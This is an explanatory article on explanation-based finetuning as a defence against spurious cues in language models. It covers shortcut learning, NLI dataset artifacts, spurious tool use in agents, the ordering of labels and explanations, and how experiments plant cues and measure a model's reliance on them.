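# Explanation-based finetuning against spurious correlations in language models

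## Spurious cues and why finetuned models learn them

Explanation-based finetuning trains a language model to write a short explanation, in ordinary prose, along with the label it predicts. The hope is that a model which must explain its labels will learn the task its trainers intended. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words across a very large body of text. Finetuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one particular task. In standard finetuning, each example contains only an input and a label. Models trained on such examples often do well on data that resemble the training set but badly on other data, because they have learned some feature that happened to accompany the label.

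In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) proposed the method under this name and tested it mainly on GPT-3, a large model from 2020 that is no longer in use. One of their experiments, in which the model decides whether a social media post is offensive, shows the problem clearly. They selected the training posts so that all 500 offensive ones mentioned a username with an "@" sign and none of the 500 inoffensive ones did. They then tested the model on posts where usernames appeared as they usually do.

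After standard finetuning on an ordinary sample of posts, GPT-3 labelled 79.0% of the test posts correctly. After finetuning on the selected posts it managed 42.6%, and since half the test posts were offensive, a coin toss would have done better. The correlation between the model's verdicts and the presence of a username was 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3 had in effect become a username detector, and it marked as offensive a harmless post to @AnonymousCookie about looking forward to a new *Planet of the Apes* film. (The score probably fell below 50% because usernames are slightly more common in inoffensive posts. In the ordinary training sample their correlation with the offensive label was −0.068.)

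The username here is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not cause it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a cue instead of performing the intended task. Shortcuts do no visible harm while the test data share the cue with the training data, but they fail under *distribution shift*, which is any difference between training and test data. Researchers call test data that differ in this way *out-of-distribution*.

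### Two rules with the same training loss

The training procedure worked as intended in the username experiment. Let *t(x)* be 1 if post *x* really is offensive and 0 otherwise, let *s(x)* be 1 if it mentions a username and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be the label. Finetuning changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p(y|x)* over the training posts, where *p(y|x)* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

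Suppose one model assigns 99% probability to "offensive" when *t(x)* = 1 and 1% when *t(x)* = 0, and a second model does the same with *s(x)*. On every training post *s(x)* = *t(x)* = *y*, so both models give the correct label 99% probability and have a loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Making both models equally more confident lowers their losses by the same amount. Adding ten thousand more posts of the same kind would also leave the losses equal, because the models disagree only about inoffensive posts with a username and offensive posts without one, and neither the training set nor the added posts include any of these.

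This limit comes from the data, so a better model would not remove it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) cite a theoretical result that out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without additional information, because spurious and causal factors look alike. An explanation attached to each label is one possible source of that information.

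Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict whether a finetuned model will use a feature. These are the evidence for or against the feature in the finetuning data and the feature's *extractability*, or how easily a simple classifier can read it off the model's internal representations after pretraining. When cue and label always coincide, the data contain no evidence against the cue, so extractability decides which feature the model uses. A pretrained model can learn to detect an "@" sign, which is a single symbol, far more easily than it can learn to recognise an insult, which requires working out what the post implies about somebody. Finetuning therefore tends to produce the username rule.

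Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested both parts of this account on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Instead of labelled answers, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for the text it produces. The model had to continue a film review in a positive tone if a target feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious cue was the word "review" before the rating. They measured extractability by minimum description length, roughly the number of bits a classifier needs to encode whether a feature is present. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. The cue and target always appeared together in training. On prompts that contained only one of them, the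 models earned more reward when the target was easy to extract relative to the cue.

### When the cue is sometimes wrong

Perfect correlations are rare outside controlled experiments. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training posts break the pattern, some of them friendly posts with usernames and others insults without them. A model that follows the username alone now gets those 50 wrong, which raises its loss, so the intended rule fits the data better than the shortcut.

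Training may not find the intended rule, because a third solution also fits. The model can use the shortcut for the 950 posts that obey it and memorise the 50 exceptions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) demonstrates this in a simple artificial task where one feature predicts the label perfectly and a shortcut does so only most of the time. Standard training reduced the loss to around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck, but the model still classified most examples by the shortcut and overfitted to the rest. The paper attributes this to a known tendency of standard training to favour the solution with the widest margin between classes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varies how predictive a feature is independently of how available it is to the model, and reaches the compatible conclusion that high availability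 can outweigh higher predictive power. The paper derives this bias mathematically for a small nonlinear network.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the real task is. Cruz and colleagues varied the share of training prompts in which the cue appeared without the target. Their easiest target needed no such counterexamples, the rating task needed about 5%, and the hardest needed 50%. They added only this type of counterexample, and in most tasks the models stopped treating the cue as sufficient but still failed on prompts that had the target without the cue. In the running example, friendly posts with usernames would teach a model that a username doesn't make a post offensive, but might not teach it to detect insults in posts without usernames.

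Ludan and colleagues measured the effect of exceptions on GPT-3 itself, using a different task and a subtler cue. A separate model grouped the inputs into two clusters by similarity, and the cue was which cluster an input fell into. The figures are for standard finetuning.

| Correlation of cue and label in training | Test accuracy, 1,000 examples | Test accuracy, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 94.4% |
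| 0.6 | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.8 | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| 1.0 | 61.4% | 58.8% |

If the two types of exception are equally common, a correlation of 0.9 means that about 50 examples in 1,000 break the pattern. Those 50 raised accuracy by almost 20 points. That is probably an overestimate, because the paper's main results give 70.6% for what appears to be the same condition as the 61.4% here. The last column fits the argument about the loss fairly well. Using four times as much data added more exceptions wherever some already existed, and accuracy rose in those cases but fell slightly where there were none.

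### Irrelevant cues and insufficient ones

The username is unrelated to the task, because a sexist remark is still sexist without it. Sentence length is also unrelated, since padding a polite post does not make it rude. But many of the features that researchers call spurious are related to the task. The standard example comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

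An NLI example has a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise, so the label is *entailment*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is *contradiction*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is *neutral*. In the common NLI datasets, words such as "not" and "never" are correlated with the *contradiction* label, and a model can learn to predict *contradiction* whenever one appears. Negation does sometimes determine the label. "The dogs are not running" contradicts the premise, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But the shortcut fails on a hypothesis like "The dogs are not asleep", which follows from the premise.

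Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, made the difference precise with two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that contain the feature and carry label *y*. It is the probability that the label would change if something else stood in the feature's place.
- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that lack the feature and carry some other label. It is the probability that inserting the feature would turn the label into *y*.

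Necessity and sufficiency are both averages over the contexts in which a feature might occur. A username scores low on both, while negation in NLI scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A good model should therefore ignore the username but read the negation together with the rest of the sentence. A method that simply makes a model ignore a feature will help with usernames but do harm with "not".

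Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes two positions. Under the broader one, every correlation between a label and a single input feature is spurious, because context can always override a single word. The narrower one reserves the term for correlations that have no direct causal explanation. Usernames are spurious cues under both definitions, while negation is one only under the broader definition, although part of its correlation with contradiction comes from a non-causal source, the habits of the people who wrote the examples.

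### Labels that leak into the data

For SNLI, a large NLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) exposed the workers' writing habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise they have not read, yet the classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

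A *dataset artifact* is a spurious cue that a dataset already contains, usually because of how people wrote or collected the data. Gururangan and colleagues traced the artifacts in SNLI to shortcuts that the crowd workers took. A quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to make the premise vaguer, so "dog" became "animal" and exact numbers became "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, workers added a purpose or a detail, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. For a contradiction, they negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged these shortcuts, because the worked example that the crowd workers received, the dog sentences above, already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

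Models trained on the full premise-hypothesis pairs scored much higher when the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label. The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

NLI hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also leak the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes NLI data written by several models, including GPT-4. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the GPT-4 data, so GPT-4's hypotheses appear to contain the crowd workers' cues in a stronger form. SNLI remains in use, artifacts included. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only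 model still associates "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction.

### Shortcuts in classifiers and agents, 2023 to 2026

A pattern in the training data can predict the label without a given model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use an automated procedure to test separately for such patterns and for the model's reliance on them. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks the hypothesis for a negation word. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

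On MultiNLI, the procedure kept ten of 625 proposed patterns. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them and the related RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation lowered that of contradiction by about 8. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that correlates with a label in the data. That is surely right in general, but this pattern shifted predictions by 7 points on average and occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. BERT and RoBERTa are also old, from 2018 and 2019; Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses.

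There is some evidence that *prompting*, which gives a model a few worked examples in its input without changing its parameters, avoids much of the problem. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) found that prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models were far less sensitive to spurious correlations in their examples than finetuned RoBERTa models were. The prompted models were also much larger and came from a different family, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of finetuning. Further training can still teach a modern model a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes OLMo-2 models trained on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence patterns. Accuracy was 0.90 to 0.94 with the familiar patterns and dropped by roughly 0.40 to 0.60 when a question used the patterns of another area. Neither larger model size nor instruction tuning (training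 to follow requests) made a difference.

The recent experiment most similar to the username experiment studied *agents*, language models that can call tools while they work on a problem. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers attached one meaningless cue to every question of one type. Three cues suggested searching and were added to the factual questions: a line imitating a web index entry, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the answer between answer tags. Three others, such as a header from a Python notebook, suggested programming and were added to the mathematics problems.

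As with the offensive posts, two rules fit the training data equally well. The agent could search when the question needs facts or when the cue is present, and it would take the same actions and earn the same reward on every training question. To find out which rule the agent had learned, Yang and colleagues gave it mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched.

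| Cue on the factual training questions | Search rate on DeepMath, with / without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The agent trained on DeepMath problems, but the habit carried over to GSM8K, a separate set of school mathematics problems of a kind it had not trained on. The largest increase was 39.2 points.

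The programming cues had almost no effect. On factual questions they changed the rate of Python calls by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, and the larger changes were no bigger than those in agents that had never seen the cue in training. Yang and colleagues explain that training had not taught the agent to do anything useful with Python, so there was no new behaviour for a cue to trigger. Over 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

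The cues also differed in what they suggest, so the researchers swapped them between the two tasks. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Search cues on the mathematics problems did not meaningfully increase needless Python calls. A sizeable shortcut therefore seems to require both a skill that training has reinforced and a cue whose meaning fits that skill. The second requirement looks like a form of extractability, since pretraining has presumably already linked a web index to searching. Each experimental condition rests on a single training run, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the small ones.

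The cue also had less effect when the training data contained exceptions to it. Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the answer-tag cue that needed a search. On DeepMath, the cue increased needless searching by 21.7 points when all of those questions needed a search, by about 12 points when 90% or 80% did, and not at all when 70% did.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss this failure because an agent may search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The training reward misses it for the same reason. When the researchers had another language model judge every tool call and deducted half a point of reward for each unnecessary one, the effect of the cues shrank to 0.3 points or less.

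## How a model is finetuned on explanations

Explanation-based finetuning changes only the text that the model learns to write, not the model's architecture or the training algorithm. Every training example therefore needs an explanation.

### Datasets that come with explanations

Much of the research uses e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset that added explanations to the roughly 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs in SNLI. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) reports that crowd workers first highlighted the words that could explain the correct label and then wrote a sentence using them. The dataset's creators mainly wanted to give readers a justification for a model's decisions, but they also hoped that explanations would help models transfer to other NLI data.

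Ross, Peters and Marasović later tested whether explanations could also reduce models' reliance on shortcuts, using NLI and commonsense questions, in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022). The following year, Ludan and colleagues proposed explanation-based finetuning as a general remedy. They use explanations only as a training signal and do not claim that the explanations reveal how the model reached its answer. Their experiments use four datasets with human-written explanations.

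| Dataset and task | Input | Explanation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Premise: "Children smiling and waving at camera". Hypothesis: "There are children present" | "The children must be present to see them smiling and waving" | True |
| CREAK: is the claim true? | "The crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells" | "The Liberty Bell is famous for having a large crack in its side" | True |
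| ComVE: which sentence makes more sense? | Two sentences about a woman jumping into a pool on a hot day, in a snowsuit (1) or a swimsuit (2) | "Snowsuits are too thick to be worn in hot weather" | Sentence 2 |
| SBIC: is the post offensive? | "@TheHout I'm not sexist, but women just shouldn't be sports announcers" | "This post implies that women are not competent" | Offensive |

The posts in the username experiment come from SBIC. For e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues merged *neutral* and *contradiction* into a single label, False, so that every task had two possible answers.

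They call their method "feature-agnostic" because the trainer does not need to know what the spurious cue is, or even that there is one. The SBIC example makes this plausible. The post contains a username, but the explanation is about the remark on women, and its writer could have produced it without suspecting that usernames could mislead a model. Many other defences require the trainer to identify the cue beforehand, whereas explanation-based finetuning requires someone who knows the task well enough to explain why each label is right. These experiments used 1,000 explanations per training set.

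### One item in four formats

The table below shows several ways to turn the e-SNLI item into training text. In every row except the last, the input begins by asking whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The target is the text the model learns to write after the input.

| Format | Input ends with | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning | Answer: | True |
| Explain-then-answer | Thoughts: | The children must be present to see them smiling and waving. Answer: True |
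| Answer-then-explain | Answer: | True. Thoughts: The children must be present to see them smiling and waving |
| Pipeline, first model | Thoughts: | The children must be present to see them smiling and waving |
| Pipeline, second model | The explanation alone, then "Answer:" | True |

Ludan and colleagues used the first two formats, with three hash signs separating input from target. The other rows show the same item in formats that other researchers use. The pipeline comes from the original e-SNLI work, in which one model wrote an explanation and a second model inferred the label from it. A single model that writes both the explanation and the label is often called a *self-rationalization* model.

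*Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2023) used a more conversational template for answer-then-explain, which would turn this item into "Yes it is true because" followed by the explanation. Starting with "yes" or "no" instead of going straight to the label raised accuracy on e-SNLI slightly, from 90.9% to 91.6% with explanations and from 87.2% to 88.4% without them.

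### The loss and what it implies at inference

Let *x* be the input, *e* the explanation and *y* the label. The losses for one item are:

- Standard finetuning: −log *p(y|x)*
- Explain-then-answer: −log *p(e|x)* − log *p(y|x,e)*
- Answer-then-explain: −log *p(y|x)* − log *p(e|x,y)*
- Pipeline: −log *p₁(e|x)* for the first model and −log *p₂(y|e)* for the second

The second and third losses are two ways of writing the same quantity, −log *p(e,y|x)*, the negative log probability of the explanation and label together. A model that learned the joint distribution perfectly would have the same loss in either order. But a language model generates text from left to right, so the label can depend on the written explanation only if the explanation comes first.

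With explain-then-answer, the model writes an explanation before the label and can use it to compute the label. With answer-then-explain, the model writes the label first, so the explanation can affect the label only through the changes that training made to the model's parameters. Whoever runs the model can stop it after the label.

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, isolated this second route. They finetuned ten open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on justifications for the answers to about 3,500 mathematics problems. They removed the label term from the loss and kept only −log *p(e|x,y)*, so the models got no direct training in giving the right answer. Accuracy still rose in 73% of model-benchmark combinations, compared with untuned models instructed to answer first and then justify. Many gains were below one percentage point.

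Kumar and Talukdar argue that the pipeline is a weaker safeguard against spurious cues than it seems. It looks like the strongest protection because the second model never sees the input, so a username could affect the verdict only by changing the explanation. But the first model has to work out the label in order to explain it, and explanations for different labels have recognisably different forms. One e-SNLI explanation for a contradiction contains the phrase "cannot be smiling and frowning", while one for a neutral pair contains "not necessarily". The second model can infer the label from such phrases. If a negation in the hypothesis led the first model to write a "cannot" explanation, the second model would probably predict contradiction.

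The same objection applies to explain-then-answer. One sample output from Ludan and colleagues' finetuned GPT-3, about whether the Brothers Grimm wrote in German, starts with "This is true", which reveals the label before the model formally gives it at the end.

A model may also favour an answer before it writes anything. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measures this on four-option medical questions, for a model finetuned on step-by-step explanations from another model. Before the model wrote any explanation, the option it eventually chose already had an average probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 before finetuning. Finetuning therefore left more room for the explanation to change the answer, but the model still leaned heavily towards its eventual choice from the start.

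### Side effects of the longer target

The explanation in the e-SNLI item has eleven words and the label has one. Suppose the model gives each explanation word a probability of 0.3 and the correct label 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. If each word is one token (the unit of text that a language model processes), the explanation adds 11 × 1.20 = 13.2 to the loss and the label adds 0.69, or about 5% of the total. Raising the probability of each explanation word from 0.3 to 0.32 would reduce the loss slightly more than raising the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 1.

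Ludan and colleagues suggest that the extra objective of generating an explanation can cause a model to underfit the label, because every parameter update must also improve the explanation. They expect the problem to be worse in models with few parameters. Underfitting may explain why finetuning on explanations slightly reduced GPT-3's accuracy on three of the four datasets when the training data contained no planted cue.

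One remedy is to weight the reasoning and the answer separately in the loss. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text, and adjusts the weights on a schedule during training. It also counts the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer, which encourages the model to stop reasoning and answer.

Ross and colleagues instead changed the mix of training data. They included each of their *n* items twice, once with only the label and once with the label and an explanation, giving 2*n* training inputs. In initial experiments, this worked better than training only on the explained copies, which they suspect makes models overfit to writing explanations. In the example above, adding the label-only copy would raise the label's share of the loss from 5% to about 9.5%, which reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

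A related design separates the two tasks completely, using one prefix to prompt the model for the label and another for the explanation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* that this cuts the connection between label and explanation, so the two may not match. Their accuracy results provide little evidence against the design, however, since a method of this kind scored about the same as answer-then-explain on the four tasks where they tested it.

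Explain-then-answer also has a problem that Chen and colleagues call rationale sensitivity. During training, the model predicts the label after reading a correct explanation from the dataset. At inference, it relies on its own explanation, which may contain mistakes it never learned to handle. Chen and colleagues found that when GPT2-Large produced an answer, nearly all the words that received the most attention were in the explanation rather than the question. A small mistake early in the explanation can therefore lead to a wrong label even when the question is easy.

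Longer targets also make finetuning cost more. Ludan and colleagues paid about $5 to finetune GPT-3 on 1,000 examples without explanations and $7 with them. The difference can be much larger at inference, because an explain-then-answer model must write a full explanation before it answers each new input. Chen and colleagues stopped their answer-then-explain model as soon as it had answered, which made it at least 50 times faster in their tests.

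Shorter explanations reduce both the imbalance and the computation. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) finetuned Mistral-7B to rate the quality of conversations. They cut the explanations to various lengths up to 150 words and found that 25 to 50 words gave results comparable to the full text.

### Whether the order matters

Ludan and colleagues put the explanation before the label, while Ross and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues put the label first. Ross and colleagues did so because a 2021 study had found that finetuned models perform better with the label first. Newer evidence on the order comes mostly from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one wrote.

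Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) compared the two orders directly in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write explanations for three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, then used the explanations to finetune the small models GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The figures below are averages over the three.

| Dataset | No explanation | Explanation first | Label first |
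|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| OpenbookQA | 58.4% | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| QuaRel | 69.8% | 73.7% | 76.9% |

Putting the label before the explanation raised accuracy by 0.6 to 9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers shuffled the words of each explanation, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.2% to 34.6% with the explanation first, but only from 70.9% to 69.6% with the label first. This fits the account that errors in the explanation carry over to the label, because a garbled explanation can have little effect on a label that comes before it.

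Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on twelve tasks with two models, GPT2-Large and T5-Large. For each model, the label-first order scored higher on nine tasks, lower on two and the same on one. They conclude that the label-first order suits simple questions and that complex ones, especially in arithmetic, benefit from reasoning first. This is plausible, but their evidence about complex questions is weak, because on GSM8K, the only task where reasoning first scored higher with both models, every score was between 5.9% and 7.0%.

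They also trained a version that chooses, for each question, whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. They finetuned one model in each order, checked which had the lower loss on each training item, and used the results to train an added module to choose the order. The combined system matched or beat both fixed orders on all twelve tasks with both models.

The effect of putting the explanation before the label varies greatly between experiments. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' GPT2-Large from 52.7% to 35.0%, compared with standard finetuning. On the same dataset, it raised the accuracy of Wadhwa and colleagues' GPT-2 from 63.1% to 67.2%. Putting the label first does not always help either. Sin and colleagues cite two studies of vision tasks in which it did worse than finetuning without reasoning.

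The order of the label and explanation seems to matter less in prompting than in finetuning. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), changing the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three datasets, mostly in favour of the label first, but did not significantly affect Gemini 1.5's. Sin and colleagues found that instructing a model to answer immediately and then justify its answer beat asking for the answer alone in about 85% of 117 tests, which included recent models such as GPT-5.4-Mini. They did not compare this with reasoning before answering, and they acknowledge that difficult problems may still need such reasoning.

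The distillation experiments may also have put the explanation-first order at a disadvantage. Wadhwa et al. and Chen et al. both gave the larger model the correct answer and asked it to explain. One of the explanations begins "The answer is B because", so a model trained on it learns to give an answer before explaining it, even though the official label comes after the explanation.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that showing the larger model the answer, with everything else unchanged, lowered the smaller model's score by 16.2 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Most of the drop came from explanations that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. The e-SNLI workers also knew the label when they wrote their explanations, but the effect is probably smaller there, because it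 takes only one step to infer that children are present from the fact that they are waving at a camera.

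## Planting a cue and measuring reliance on it

Testing whether explanations protect a model from a shortcut requires training data in which a known cue predicts the label and test data in which it no longer does. Ludan and colleagues obtained both by selecting examples from existing datasets without changing any text or labels, so every training example still illustrated the intended task.

### Sorting examples into four cells

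In a task with two labels, each example falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and on whether it contains the cue. The skewed training set draws on only two of them. For usernames in SBIC, the cells are:

| | With a username | Without a username |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Keep 500 | Discard |
| Not offensive | Discard | Keep 500 |

The offensive post to @TheHout about women and sports can therefore be included in the skewed training set, but the harmless one to @AnonymousCookie about *Planet of the Apes* cannot. Ludan and colleagues also drew an unskewed training set of 1,000 examples and a test set of 500, without filtering either by cue. All three sets are split evenly between the two labels. For each finetuning method, they trained one model on the skewed set and another on the unskewed set, then evaluated both on the test set.

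Putting some examples from the discarded cells back in weakens the cue. If *k* of the 500 examples with each label come from a discarded cell, the correlation between cue and label is 1 − *k*/250. Taking 100 examples from each discarded cell gives a correlation of 0.6, taking 200 gives 0.2, and taking 250 gives 0, which makes the cue uninformative. This control is the design's main advantage over datasets with naturally occurring artifacts, where nobody sets the correlation and several cues may overlap. The main experiments use the worst case, a correlation of 1.0.

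Filtering works only for cues that already occur often enough with the chosen label, and it also selects for other features that tend to accompany the cue. For example, posts with usernames are often replies, so the offensive training posts were probably more conversational than usual. A model could partly have learned that tone instead of the "@" sign, and the results would look much the same.

### The cues

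Ludan and colleagues planted four general cues in all four datasets. They also planted one specific cue in each dataset, chosen to resemble something that could occur there naturally.

| Cue | Dataset | The cue is present when |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | All | The input has more characters than the median training input |
| Present tense | All | The first verb is in the present tense |
| Plural noun | All | The first noun is plural |
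| Embedding cluster | All | The input belongs to a chosen one of two clusters of similar inputs |
| Female words | e-SNLI | The premise contains a word such as "woman", "girl" or "lady" |
| Username mention | SBIC | The post contains an "@" sign |
| Perplexity | CREAK | The claim has a higher perplexity than the median claim |
| Swapped word | ComVE | The first word that differs between the two sentences is a noun |

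Standard language software identified the verbs and nouns. The clusters are based on vectors that the model Sentence-BERT produced to represent each input's meaning. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts a text.

In each dataset, the cue always appears with the same label, which is True in CREAK and e-SNLI, Offensive in SBIC, and Sentence 1 in ComVE. In the ComVE item about the snowsuit and the swimsuit, the swapped word is a noun, but the right answer is Sentence 2, so the filter for that cue would discard the item.

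Five claims from CREAK show how the general cues work in practice:

| Claim | Long | Present tense | Plural noun | Chosen cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The central organ for helping blood circulate is the Kidney" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Most humans use both Eyes together" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Works by the Brothers Grimm were originally written in German" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Street art means graffiti which is illegal" | No | Yes | No | No |
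| "Alan Greenspan was a comedian for a sketch show" | No | No | No | Yes |

The definitions only roughly match the cues' names. The kidney claim doesn't count as present tense even though its main verb is "is", presumably because "helping" comes first. Ludan and colleagues included the clusters as a cue that people would find hard to notice. But the clusters may partly follow subject matter, although five claims are too few to be sure. Both claims in the chosen cluster are about named people, and the other three are not.

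### Accuracy drop and prediction-feature correlation

The *accuracy drop* is a model's accuracy after training on skewed data minus its accuracy after training on unskewed data, both measured on the unskewed test set. It is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means a more robust model. With the length cue on e-SNLI, GPT-3 with standard finetuning scored 69.8% after skewed training and 91.6% after unskewed training, a drop of −21.8 points. With explanations, it scored 76.2% and 89.2%, a drop of −13.0 points. Each method is compared with its own baseline, so the accuracy drop does not reflect the lower accuracy of finetuning with explanations on unskewed data.

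*Prediction-feature correlation* ignores whether the answers are right and measures only how closely they follow the cue. It is the Matthews correlation between the predicted label and the presence of the cue. Let *n*₁₁ be the number of test examples with the cue that the model labels positive, and *n*₀₁ the number with the cue that it labels negative. Let *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₀ be the corresponding numbers for examples without the cue. Then

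*r* = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √[(*n*₁₁ + *n*₁₀)(*n*₀₁ + *n*₀₀)(*n*₁₁ + *n*₀₁)(*n*₁₀ + *n*₀₀)]

Suppose a model labels 200 of 250 posts with a username "offensive" and 50 of 250 posts without one. The numerator is 200 × 200 − 50 × 50 = 37,500, the denominator is 250² = 62,500, and *r* is 0.6. The difference between the rates of "offensive" labels in the two groups, 80% and 20%, is also 0.6. This difference and *r* are always equal when half of the examples contain the cue and half of the predictions are positive.

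A correlation of zero is ideal only if the cue and the true label are unrelated in the test data. If a model got every answer right, its predictions would correlate with the cue exactly as much as the labels do. In the ordinary SBIC training sample, the embedding cluster has a correlation of 0.378 with the offensive label, which Ludan and colleagues acknowledge as an exception to their claim that the set is unskewed. They infer that offensive posts cluster together. After standard finetuning on the skewed set, GPT-3's predictions had a correlation of 0.430 with the cluster, only slightly more than a perfect classifier's probably would. The cluster also may not be a spurious cue on SBIC at all, since it reflects what the posts are about.

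Ludan and colleagues call one method more robust than another if it has both a smaller accuracy drop and a lower prediction-feature correlation. A very poor classifier can meet both conditions, so the two measures mean little without the accuracy itself. With the cluster cue on e-SNLI, standard finetuning gave the small model BART-base a drop of 31.6 points and a correlation of 0.854, while finetuning with explanations gave a drop of 5.6 points and a correlation of 0.301. But accuracy after the drop was 40.6% with explanations, compared with 54.0% for standard finetuning, because the model with explanations had reached only 46.2% on ordinary data.

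### Estimating how often a model follows the cue

The cue decides the answer more often than a drop of 21.8 points suggests, because a model that follows the cue still gets about half of a balanced test right. A simple calculation, which is not from Ludan and colleagues, converts the drop into a share of test examples.

Suppose the model follows the cue on a share *p* of the examples and otherwise has the accuracy *a* that it reached after unskewed training. If the cue is independent of the label in the test set, following it gives the right answer half the time. The accuracy *A* after skewed training is then

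*A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = (*a* − *A*) / (*a* − 0.5)

For the length cue on e-SNLI:

- Standard finetuning: *p* = (0.916 − 0.698) / (0.916 − 0.5) = 0.52
- Explanation-based finetuning: *p* = (0.892 − 0.762) / (0.892 − 0.5) = 0.33

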